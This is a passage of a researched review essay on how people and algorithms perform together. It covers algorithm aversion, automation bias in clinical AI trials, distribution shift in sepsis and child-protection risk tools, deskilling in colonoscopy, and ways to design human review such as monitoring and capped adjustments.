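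The comparison with the better partner uses only 54 of the 451 experiments, because the rest did not measure the AI alone. Because the review includes only peer-reviewed work, many of the models were probably well behind the best ones available when it came out in October 2026. The review is therefore better evidence about the first generations of chatbots than about current systems.

AI agents did almost all the work of the review, from finding the papers to extracting the figures. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90% of the decisions on which abstracts to keep and 83% of those on which full papers to include. It found no wrong figures in its sample of 30. These checks are small, but it would take many random mistakes to produce the same pattern as the 2024 review by chance.

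### How far the averages reach

All 370 comparisons in the 2024 review come from laboratory or online experiments. People in such experiments usually see much the same facts as the AI, so they have little information that it lacks. Berger and colleagues cite Hullman, Kale and Hartline's argument that some experiments don't give even a perfectly rational person enough information to find the right answer. A poor result on such tasks is weak evidence about people's judgment.

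Many of the participants were also crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay and may not try very hard. In the 164 comparisons that used them, synergy averaged −0.29, compared with −0.14 in the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. Experts and non-experts both averaged −0.23. So inexperienced or careless participants probably don't explain the overall loss, although few of the experts were working under the conditions of their real jobs.

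The choice of tasks may matter more. In comments published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a reviewer of an early version of the paper noted that researchers tend to study tasks on which AI does well. If so, the experiments over-represent the situation in which pairs do worse than the better of the two. The reviewer also worried that the experiments could miss rare, serious errors. With about 30 tasks per person, an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases would seldom appear.

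The results also vary widely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that only about 2% of the variation between their comparisons is due to chance, while about 74% is due to differences between experiments and 24% to differences between comparisons within the same experiment. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor forecast of the result at any particular hospital or company.

"The better of the two" is a demanding benchmark because researchers identify the better partner only after seeing the results, so chance can inflate its score. Suppose a person and an AI are both really 75% accurate, and each measurement has a typical error of 4 points. The higher of the two measured scores will be about 77% on average. A pair that is really 76% accurate will therefore tend to look worse than the better partner, even though it is slightly better than both. This bias shrinks as the gap between the two partners'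 accuracy grows.

An organisation that doesn't know which partner is better might reasonably use both. In the 2024 review, pairs scored 0.23 below the better partner on average but 1.14 above the worse one, so combining them lowered performance much less than relying on the worse one would have. But the organisation can test which arrangement works best. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro recommends randomised tests of people alone, AI alone and the two together, and says that companies tend to overestimate how well their existing arrangements work.

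## Why do people overrule correct algorithms and accept wrong ones?

When people working with AI do worse than the AI alone, they have usually picked the wrong side in some of their disagreements with it, either by overruling the algorithm when it was right or by accepting its answer when it was wrong. Most studies cover only one of these mistakes. Research on algorithm aversion is about why people reject an algorithm that is more accurate than the alternative, and research on automation bias is about why they accept a wrong answer because an algorithm gave it.

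### Too much trust and too little

Both mistakes appear in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a language model that looks up and cites medical sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper's counts imply that CORA alone was right about 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have been more accurate if they had always copied its answer.

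In 219 of the 736 answers, either the doctor or CORA was right at first and the other was wrong.

| | Doctor followed CORA | Doctor overruled CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right (171) | 110 | 61 |
| CORA wrong (48) | 17 | 31 |

The doctors made 78 mistakes in 219 cases, wrongly overruling CORA 61 times and wrongly following it 17 times. The next table shows how many mistakes they would have made if they had trusted CORA more or less, or had been better at spotting its errors.

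| | Right answers overruled | Wrong answers accepted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follow CORA | 171 | 0 | 171 |
| Follow it as often as the doctors did, but at random | 72 | 28 | 100 |
| What the doctors did | 61 | 17 | 78 |
| Always follow CORA | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| Follow 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones | 17 | 5 | 22 |

If doctors trusted CORA more in every case, they would overrule fewer of its right answers but accept more of its wrong ones. Always following CORA would have been better than what the doctors did, because it was right in 78% of these disagreements. If it had been right in only 22%, always following it would have been the worst policy in the table.

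People can reduce both kinds of mistake only by getting better at telling the algorithm's right answers from its wrong ones. The doctors had some of this skill, since they made 78 mistakes and would have made 100 by choosing at random.

These figures pool all 46 doctors, so they don't prove that any one doctor made both mistakes, but one easily could. A doctor who follows the model only when she feels unsure will overrule it when she is confident in a wrong answer, and will accept its errors when she doubts her own correct answer. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment also moved too little towards the AI's estimate for some patients and in the wrong direction for others.

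### Aversion and appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people turn against algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In the first of five experiments, 361 people predicted how well business students had done, using the same facts from the students' applications as a statistical model. Some first went through 15 practice cases, in which they learned each student's true result and saw the model's forecast, their own, or both. Everyone then chose whether their pay for the next ten forecasts would depend on the model's accuracy or their own.

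On this task, the model's forecasts were more accurate than people's, with a correlation of 0.53 with the students' results, compared with 0.16. But participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, while those who had seen only their own, worse forecasts were no less likely to rely on themselves. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people tended to choose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one experiment the difference could have been due to chance.

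People were less willing to use the model after seeing it perform, even when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so pride in their own forecasts can't fully explain their reluctance.

Disappointment may be part of the explanation. In another experiment, participants predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get 30 of the 50 ranks exactly right, but it got about 6. They expected to get 17 right themselves, but people got about 2. Yet seeing their own mistakes barely lowered participants' confidence in themselves.

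Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite, that people follow advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm. They asked people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, suggested 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and let them guess again. On average, people moved 45% of the way towards the suggestion when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told it came from other people. The label had a similar effect when participants forecast songs' chart positions or guessed how attractive one stranger would find another. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and the researchers expected the reverse.

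The two papers are compatible because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model's mistakes also preferred it or had no clear preference. People's choices also depend on the alternative to the algorithm. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, 88% of participants chose an algorithm's estimate over another person's, but only 66% chose it over their own.

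People can also prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's and still trust it too little. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people. Participants would have been most accurate if they had adopted it completely, but they moved their own estimates only 34% of the way towards it. In an experiment on forecasting world events, 70 national security professionals gave advice even less weight, largely ignoring it whether it came from people or an algorithm. With the algorithm's advice, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary online participants.

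Later reviews confirm that attitudes depend on the task. MIT Sloan describes a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies comparing people's preferences for AI and humans. MIT's *How we really judge AI* reports that people preferred AI only when they thought it more capable than a human and saw no need for personal treatment. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results on consumers and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. These reviews measure people's preferences, which may be only weakly related to how well people spot an algorithm's errors.

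### Automation bias

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, where it takes two forms. A pilot may miss a problem because no alarm has sounded, or may act on a false alarm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies found both forms in settings such as aviation long before today's AI tools. Radiologists can make the same mistakes. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study in which wrong prompts from detection software made radiologists miss cancers they had caught without the software.

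*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings, AI right | Correct ratings, AI wrong |
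|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, not with no suggestion, so the gaps may partly reflect how much the right suggestions helped. The very experienced radiologists were much better than the others at resisting wrong suggestions and did no worse when the suggestions were right. So they weren't simply less trusting, whereas Logg's security experts seem to have been.

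Some of what researchers call automation bias may be a tendency to follow wrong advice whether it comes from a machine or a person. *Source-Dependent Deference* also describes a study by Gaube and colleagues, who gave people advice written by humans but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried.

Doctors trained to check a language model can be misled too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases after taking a 20-hour course on AI diagnosis. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the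 others scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

That difference is an average over all six cases. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether advice this unreliable is worse than none. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, included that comparison. Right advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they had been without any.

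Experiments with planted errors are designed to detect too much trust in an algorithm, while Dietvorst's experiments could detect only too little, because relying on the model was always the better choice. Both sets of findings can therefore be correct for their own experiments, but they don't show which mistake an organisation's staff make more often.

Measured rates of automation bias also depend on which cases researchers include in the denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI. They report that wrong guidance overturned a correct estimate about 7% of the time. In Chanda's study, doctors switched from a right answer to a wrong one from CORA in 2% of all cases, but in 35% of the 48 cases where they were right at first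 and CORA was wrong.

Evidence from ordinary practice is less alarming but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. They could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This may mean that the doctors thought for themselves or that they paid the chatbot little attention.

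### Where the mistakes come from

One possible cause is that people, like the bail judges, often don't find out which of their overrides were wrong. Logg and colleagues add that some forecasts take decades to check. But feedback didn't help Dietvorst's participants, who learned the true result after every practice case and then moved towards the less accurate human forecasts. In the first experiment, the model's forecasts were off by 23 percentile points on average and people's by 27. A difference that small is hard to notice in 15 cases, while the model's individual mistakes are easy to see.

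Even a very good algorithm will soon make a visible mistake. If it is right 95% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 20 cases is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Someone who abandons an algorithm after its first error will therefore end up abandoning almost every algorithm, including those that make far fewer errors than she does. (Some bail judges overreacted to single bad cases in a similar way.)

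Language models' wrong answers can also sound as fluent and confident as their right ones. Some of the trainee family doctors interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German study, thought this could bias them. That's plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested it directly. Automation bias can also occur without fluent prose, since the suggestions that misled Dratsch's radiologists were just categories on a scale.

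Workload might matter because checking an answer takes time and attention. Rosbach and colleagues gave pathologists a time limit for half of the images. The pathologists relied more on the AI under the limit, but wrong guidance did not overturn their correct estimates more often. When it did overturn them, the final estimates were further from the truth under the limit than without it. Rosbach and colleagues also cite earlier studies with conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely on automation more or less. The difficulty of checking also seems to matter, and *Cognitive reshaping* reports that people defer more to an AI when its answer is harder to verify.

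Fear of blame could lead people to accept wrong algorithms or to overrule correct ones. A doctor who follows a wrong warning can blame the software, while one who rejects a correct warning may struggle to defend her decision. Official recommendations may have protected Kentucky's bail judges from blame in the same way. But Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person, which would encourage overrides. Neither example shows how legal liability changes what doctors do.

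### Can people learn to tell right answers from wrong ones?

Explanations can make an algorithm's answer more convincing whether or not it is right, so they don't always help people see when the algorithm has gone wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations increased over-reliance on AI, and others in which they reduced it because checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. Checking is easy when the explanation is a quoted sentence that settles the question, but it may not be when the explanation is a shaded area on an X-ray, because the radiologist still has to decide what the shading means.

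In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, advice from a systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. With a standard AI and explanations, accuracy was more than 4 percentage points higher than without AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

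In Chanda's study, doctors trusted CORA's answers more when they thought at least one cited source supported them, whether the answers were right or wrong. When CORA's right answer could have corrected a doctor's mistake, doctors adopted it 77% of the time if they thought it had support and 34% if they thought it had none. When CORA was wrong, they gave up their own right answer in 65% of cases if they thought CORA's answer had support and 8% if they thought it had none.

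The doctors had good reason to pay attention to the sources. In the 219 disagreements where one side was right, CORA was right 84% of the time when the doctor saw support for its answer and 67% of the time when she didn't. But even in the 75 cases where she saw no support, CORA was right twice as often as the doctor, yet she kept her own answer in 56 of them. The doctors had also committed to an answer before they saw the sources, so some may have judged a source unhelpful because it contradicted them.

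A confidence rating can improve people's choices if it tends to be lower for wrong answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of 72 doctors with AI training, using a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. All the doctors could consult ChatGPT's recommendations for six cases, and the recommendations for three of those cases contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical confidence rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

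The ratings came from three other language models, so they amounted to a second opinion. The trial is good evidence that people can use a second opinion to catch errors, as they did with the warnings about difficult birds. It doesn't show that an AI's confidence in its own answers would work as well, and it can't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the benchmark figure.

The evidence on training is weaker. Every doctor in both planted-error trials had some AI training, so the trials show that trained doctors can still follow wrong advice, but not whether training helps. Testing that would require an untrained group and enough correct recommendations to show whether training had only made doctors more suspicious.

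*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people over-rely on an AI less when they give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which laypeople and doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first.

But people who defer less also ignore more good advice. In the kidney trial and in Chanda's study, doctors answered first and then often stuck to wrong answers that the model could have corrected. Neither study had a group that saw the model's answer first, so the order may not be the cause. Everett's trial compared the two orders, and doctors scored slightly higher when they saw the model's analysis first. Requiring people to answer first may therefore mainly lower their trust in the algorithm, which would help if the algorithm is poor and hurt if it is good.

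## Does human review protect against changed conditions and new kinds of error?

Most of the studies so far tested algorithms on cases much like those used to build them. Someone who accepts their results can still defend human review as a safeguard that slightly lowers accuracy in normal times but helps when conditions change.

Suppose an algorithm alone is right in 90% of cases under normal conditions and 60% after conditions change, and that with a human reviewer it is right in 88% and 70%. Review then lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points under normal conditions and raises it by 10 after the change. It raises overall accuracy if more than a sixth of cases arise under the changed conditions. If errors do more harm under those conditions, review can be worthwhile even when they make up a smaller share of cases.

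This argument rests on three claims: algorithms get worse when conditions change, people notice, and people then correct the answers in the right direction.

### When conditions change

Distribution shift occurs when the cases an algorithm is used on differ from those it was built and tested on. For example, a supermarket's forecasting software may have been trained on sales from years with no competitor nearby. If a rival opens across the road, the software will forecast too many sales until it has enough new data.

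In medicine, the conditions a model works under can change just because it is moved to another hospital. *Transforming sepsis management* attributes the uneven performance of sepsis models to differences between hospitals in patients, practices and data quality. Conditions can also change when staff record the same facts differently. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions. One manager complained that counties in her state calculated the same risk score in different ways, because the state had told the counties to use the data fields however made most sense to them.

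Epic, a maker of patient-record software, supplies a sepsis model that hospitals across the United States have used. The first version had fixed weights, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Epic's own tests at three sites suggested that the model would score a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three later studies, with a combined sample of 922,754, and reports a figure of 65%. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, individual results ranged from 47%, which is worse than chance, to 83%, the top of the range in Epic's own tests.

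Some of this variation may come from differences in how researchers define sepsis and measure the model's performance. Epic released a second version in November 2022, which it trains on local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports figures of 82% to 92% for this version in four health systems, though it still gave many false alarms. The second version also uses a more flexible type of model, so local training may not be the only reason for the improvement.

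Human review didn't prevent the first version's failure, even though its alerts had no effect until a clinician acted on them. The published evidence comes from researchers who compared the model's scores with many patients' records. Clinicians may well have distrusted the alerts, but a nurse who sees several false alarms in a week can't easily tell that a model is bad, because even a good sepsis model produces many. According to the study of the second version, health systems commonly adopt such tools without first testing them on their own patients.

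### People facing unfamiliar cases

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, deliberately created differences between training and test data. For the first task, they trained a simple model on defendants aged 25 or over to predict whether someone released before trial would miss court or be arrested again. They then tested it on defendants from that age group and on younger ones. A second task used the data behind ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS to predict reoffending, with a similar split by age. The third task was to predict a person's profession from an online biography, and the unfamiliar biographies were shorter than any in the training data.

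| Task | Model alone, familiar cases | People alone, familiar cases | Model alone, unfamiliar cases | People alone, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial misconduct | 68.4% | 60.9% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS data) | 65.5% | 60.0% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 63.5% | 76.6% | 68.4% |

The model did worse on the unfamiliar cases in all three tasks, which is a premise of the insurance argument. But people also did worse on younger defendants. Their accuracy there was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, so they could offer little help when the model failed.

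For each task, Liu and colleagues divided 1,296 online workers into six groups. One group had no help, and the others saw different combinations of the model's predictions and explanations, during training or while they answered. On familiar cases, every group scored below the model. On unfamiliar cases, the groups scored about the same as the model in the two tasks about defendants and clearly below it in the task about professions. No group significantly beat the model on unfamiliar cases in any task.

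People showed some signs of noticing the model's failures. In the pretrial misconduct task, they agreed with its wrong answers less often when the defendants were young, but most groups also agreed less often with its right answers, which undid part of the benefit. In the profession task, people with help from the model accepted its wrong answers about as often on unfamiliar biographies as on familiar ones.

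These workers had no experience predicting what defendants would do, and saw only seven facts about each one, all of which the model also used. A judge who has dealt with young defendants for years would know something about them that the model's training data left out. So the experiment is good evidence that simply adding a person doesn't protect against changed conditions, but weaker evidence about experts who already know those conditions.

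### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

The best evidence for human review comes from a fault in a real system. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving the screeners on its child-maltreatment hotline a risk score from 1 to 20. The score used public records about the family to estimate how likely a child was to be taken into care or reported again. Screeners heard the allegation, could look up the records themselves, and decided whether to send an investigator. The system labeled some of the riskiest cases "mandatory", and screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate those.

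The fault made some record searches return zero when they should have found something, so the screen sometimes displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions in a dataset of 11,802 reports. Screeners investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

The screeners also seem to have caught scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of cases whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. After investigators visited, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the screeners chose well when they departed from the score. They were worse at recognising scores that were too high, except at the top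 of the scale.

However, a screener who never looked at the score would produce much the same pattern, because she would rely on the call and the real records, which match the correct score better than the faulty one. The screeners didn't ignore the tool completely: investigations of cases that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71% after it was introduced. But they may have given the score only a little weight, which could explain part of the difference between 66% and 57% even if no one spotted an error.

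The screeners also don't seem to have realized that the tool was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest they might have found the fault if the tool had shown the facts behind each score, though they might instead have trusted those facts and stopped checking the records.

Conditions in Allegheny County were unusually favourable to human review. The correct records were still available, most wrong scores were close to the right ones, and the screeners had learned to do the job without a score. If the world itself changes, as when a new disease appears, reviewers can't look up the right answer, and their experience may be as out of date as the algorithm's training data.

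### Accuracy and fairness in child protection

It isn't clear whether the screeners' decisions were more accurate overall than the tool's would have been. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, compared them with a policy of investigating every child the tool rated high risk. In their original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the screeners using it for 46.5%. The county then sent the researchers better data, partly because the old files sometimes gave one child several identity numbers. With the new data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the screeners for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues now think neither result supports a clear conclusion.

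The measure of accuracy is also partly circular, because an investigation can lead to a child's removal from home, and removal then counts as evidence that the child was at high risk. Screeners may also have had an aim other than predicting what would happen over the following years, such as responding to the particular allegation.

When the data changed, the results on race changed less. The tool alone would have sent investigators to 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Screeners using the tool sent them to 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022) gives the example of a screener who dismissed a prison sentence from ten years earlier as irrelevant to the family's current situation.

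The screeners must have narrowed the gap partly by choosing differently, and not just by investigating fewer children than the tool would have. If the county had investigated only the children with a mandatory label, a much smaller group, the gap would still have been 11.7 points.

Katherine Rittenhouse and colleagues found that introducing the tool reduced racial disparities in investigations and removals. This is compatible with Stapleton's result, because Rittenhouse compares screeners with and without the tool, while Stapleton compares screeners who had the tool with the tool alone. Overrides don't necessarily make decisions fairer elsewhere. Riley cites studies of bail in which judges' overrides more often favoured white defendants.

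A randomised trial of a similar tool in another county gives better evidence on children's welfare. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) gave teams of social workers access to a risk score for randomly chosen families in a sample of 4,681. Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same.

The trial tested only social workers using the tool, because Grimon and Mills couldn't legally test the algorithm alone. They estimated how the algorithm would have done and concluded that the social workers with the tool probably did better. The teams didn't simply investigate more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the tool, which was based on a family's history, prompted them to discuss what had changed since. A model based on past records can easily miss such changes, so the result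 gives some support to the argument for human review as insurance. But the trial took place under ordinary conditions, so it didn't measure how well the teams would do if conditions shifted or the tool developed a fault.

### Errors too rare to watch for

Reviewers have more trouble with algorithms that seldom fail. Suppose an algorithm is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a reviewer checks 40 cases a day. She will see an error about once every five working weeks. Suppose also that she doubts 90% of the wrong answers and only 2% of the right ones. In 10,000 cases she will doubt 9 of the 10 errors and about 200 correct answers. If she overrides the algorithm whenever she has doubts, she will introduce about 22 errors for each one she corrects. To avoid this, she needs a way to check her doubts before acting on them.

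This calculation holds only if the reviewer stays alert. People who watch for rare events tend to become less attentive the longer nothing happens, and a reviewer who has agreed with the algorithm hundreds of times in a row has little reason to read the next case closely.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites two experiments that suggest AI affects attention. In one, people's eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when an AI was also checking for polyps. In the other, doctors found fewer cancers on mammograms when they expected an AI to help. Both experiments tested the effect of having an AI, not the effect of its error rate, so they are only indirect evidence about rare errors.

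Reviewers should find a sudden, severe shift easier to spot, because errors are then no longer rare. They are more likely to miss a slow decline in accuracy or a failure that affects only a small group of patients.

### Loss of skill

Human review protects against an algorithm's failures only if people also stay good at the job while the algorithm does much of it. Budzyń and colleagues studied this at four Polish clinics that introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021. The clinics then used the AI for colonoscopies on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. It excluded the first 100 procedures at each clinic after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

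Before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. If AI caused the fall, even very experienced people can quickly become worse at working without it.

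But the patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics had room for more people from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 (including those with AI). Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the two groups of patients probably still differ after the statistical adjustments. She adds that the study didn't record how long doctors examined the bowel while withdrawing the scope, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find. If doctors worked faster because the clinics were busier, they could have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill.

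The results for procedures with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, also lower than the 28.4% from before they had the AI, although this kind of AI usually raised detection in earlier trials. The doctors may have lost so much skill that the AI couldn't make up for it, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the fall in this group may be random variation. The number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed in the procedures without AI, so there is no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths, though these were rare.

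Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time didn't cause the fall, because such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in so short a period. The same reasoning makes it less likely that the doctors forgot how to find adenomas. Doctors who had grown used to a marker on the screen may have searched less carefully when it was off. They might be able to correct that more quickly than a real loss of skill.

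New staff may never acquire the skill. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that less experienced workers on a child-abuse hotline followed the risk score more closely than senior workers who had done the job before the tool existed. This difference doesn't show which group made better decisions. But the screeners in Allegheny County had also learned the job without a score, so people who have always had one may not handle faulty scores as well. Yuichi Mori, one of Budzyń's co-authors, told Scientific American that there is no established way to prevent the loss of skill.

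### Reviewing cases or monitoring totals

An organisation can also look for changed conditions by checking whether the algorithm's predictions come true, or whether its input data have changed. Both methods use many cases at once, which makes it much easier to tell a real decline from bad luck.

Suppose an algorithm's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. A reviewer who learns the outcomes of 20 cases should expect two errors before the fall and four after it. If she raises the alarm at four or more errors, she has only a 59% chance of detecting the fall and a 13% chance of a false alarm. An analyst with 500 outcomes should expect 50 errors before the fall and 100 after it. If he raises the alarm at 70 or more, he will almost always detect the fall and will very rarely raise a false alarm.

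The main drawback of monitoring outcomes is that it can be slow. The tool in Grimon and Mills's trial predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years, so the county could take that long to find out that the predictions had got worse. People's decisions also affect the outcomes. If doctors prevent sepsis by responding early to a warning, the warning will look like a false alarm in the records even though it was useful. Some outcomes may also be missing, as in the bail studies.

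Monitoring the input data can reveal errors without waiting for outcomes. In Allegheny County, the fault made the tool record zeros for things that families had in their files. Someone who compared the share of zeros each week with the share in the older data could have noticed the problem quickly. The same method could reveal that one county had started to record defendants' histories differently from the rest.

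Input data can look normal even when their relationship to outcomes has changed. If a new treatment halves the death rate from a disease, patients may arrive with the same symptoms and test results as before, and the algorithm will overestimate their risk. Detecting the error requires outcome data or someone who knows about the treatment. Inputs can also change without making the predictions worse, so monitoring them can lead to false alarms.

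A person who reviews individual cases can act on what she knows before outcomes arrive, and can catch problems too rare to show up in the totals. The Nevada patient with the dialysis catheter is an example, because one unusual patient would have barely changed the hospital's statistics.

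## How can human review be arranged so that it adds accuracy?

An organisation that wants people to review individual cases can choose which cases they see, how far they can change the algorithm's prediction, and whether their opinion decides the case or is used as an input to a formula. These choices affect how good a reviewer has to be for the review to improve accuracy.

### Putting the reviewer's opinion into the formula

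Sawyer suggested that experts supply judgments and a formula combine them, an approach with a good record. In all five of Blattberg and Hoch's business settings, for example, combining the manager's forecast with the model's was more accurate than using either alone.

Combining a reviewer's judgment with an algorithm's is harder when both give only yes-or-no answers. Suppose the algorithm is right in 80% of cases and the reviewer in 70%. A formula that weights the two answers by their past accuracy will always give the algorithm's answer, even when the reviewer disagrees.

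A human reviewer can add accuracy if she also says how sure she is. Suppose the algorithm is right 80% of the time, the answers she calls nearly certain have been right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 such cases, she will be right and the algorithm wrong in 18, and the reverse in 8, so a formula that combines their predictions should follow her when she is nearly certain. When she is less sure, it should follow the algorithm, because she will be wrong in most of their disagreements. This solves part of the broken-leg problem, because the formula gives her near-certainty about a man in a hip cast more weight than a hunch.

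The method works only if people are more often right when they feel sure. In Leli and Filskov's study, clinicians' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The reviewer also has to answer before she sees the algorithm's answer, or hers won't be independent of it. She still has to judge every case. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, call this a major drawback for radiologists, because it saves them no work.

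### Limiting how far people can move the answer

Capping how far people can adjust a model's forecast limits the damage from a bad adjustment. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested caps by asking people to predict high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Participants saw the same nine facts about each student that a statistical model used, and they earned more for accurate forecasts. They knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

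In the first experiment, 32% of participants chose the model over their own forecasts when they couldn't change its answers, compared with 76% when they could move each answer by up to 10 percentiles. In a second experiment, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its answers. That rose to 71% when they could move each answer by up to 10 percentiles and 68% when they could move it by up to 2, so the size of the limit made little difference.

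The third experiment tested whether people would keep using a capped method after seeing it make mistakes. The 818 participants made ten forecasts with an assigned method, learned how far off they were, and then chose a method for ten more.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Own forecasts | 24.50 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.25 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.20 |
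| Model, adjusted by up to 10 percentiles | 17.90 |

Participants chose their own methods, so the table may partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one. But the researchers randomly offered each person either the capped or the free version, and those offered the capped version made smaller errors. This is good evidence that capped adjustments are more accurate than free ones.

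These results don't show that capped adjustments are better than none, since the difference between 17.90 and 18.20 could easily be chance. In the first round, when the researchers assigned the methods, people who had to use the model's predictions unchanged did slightly better than those whose adjustments were capped, though that could also be chance. The cap helped mainly by getting people to accept a model they would otherwise have rejected, which matters much more when staff are free to ignore the model.

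These participants also had no information that the model lacked. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that a tight cap may not help where people have important information that the model lacks. This seems to be true of sales forecasting, since the manufacturers' larger changes went in the right direction much more often than their smaller ones. A cap would have reduced the changes that managers had most reason to make.

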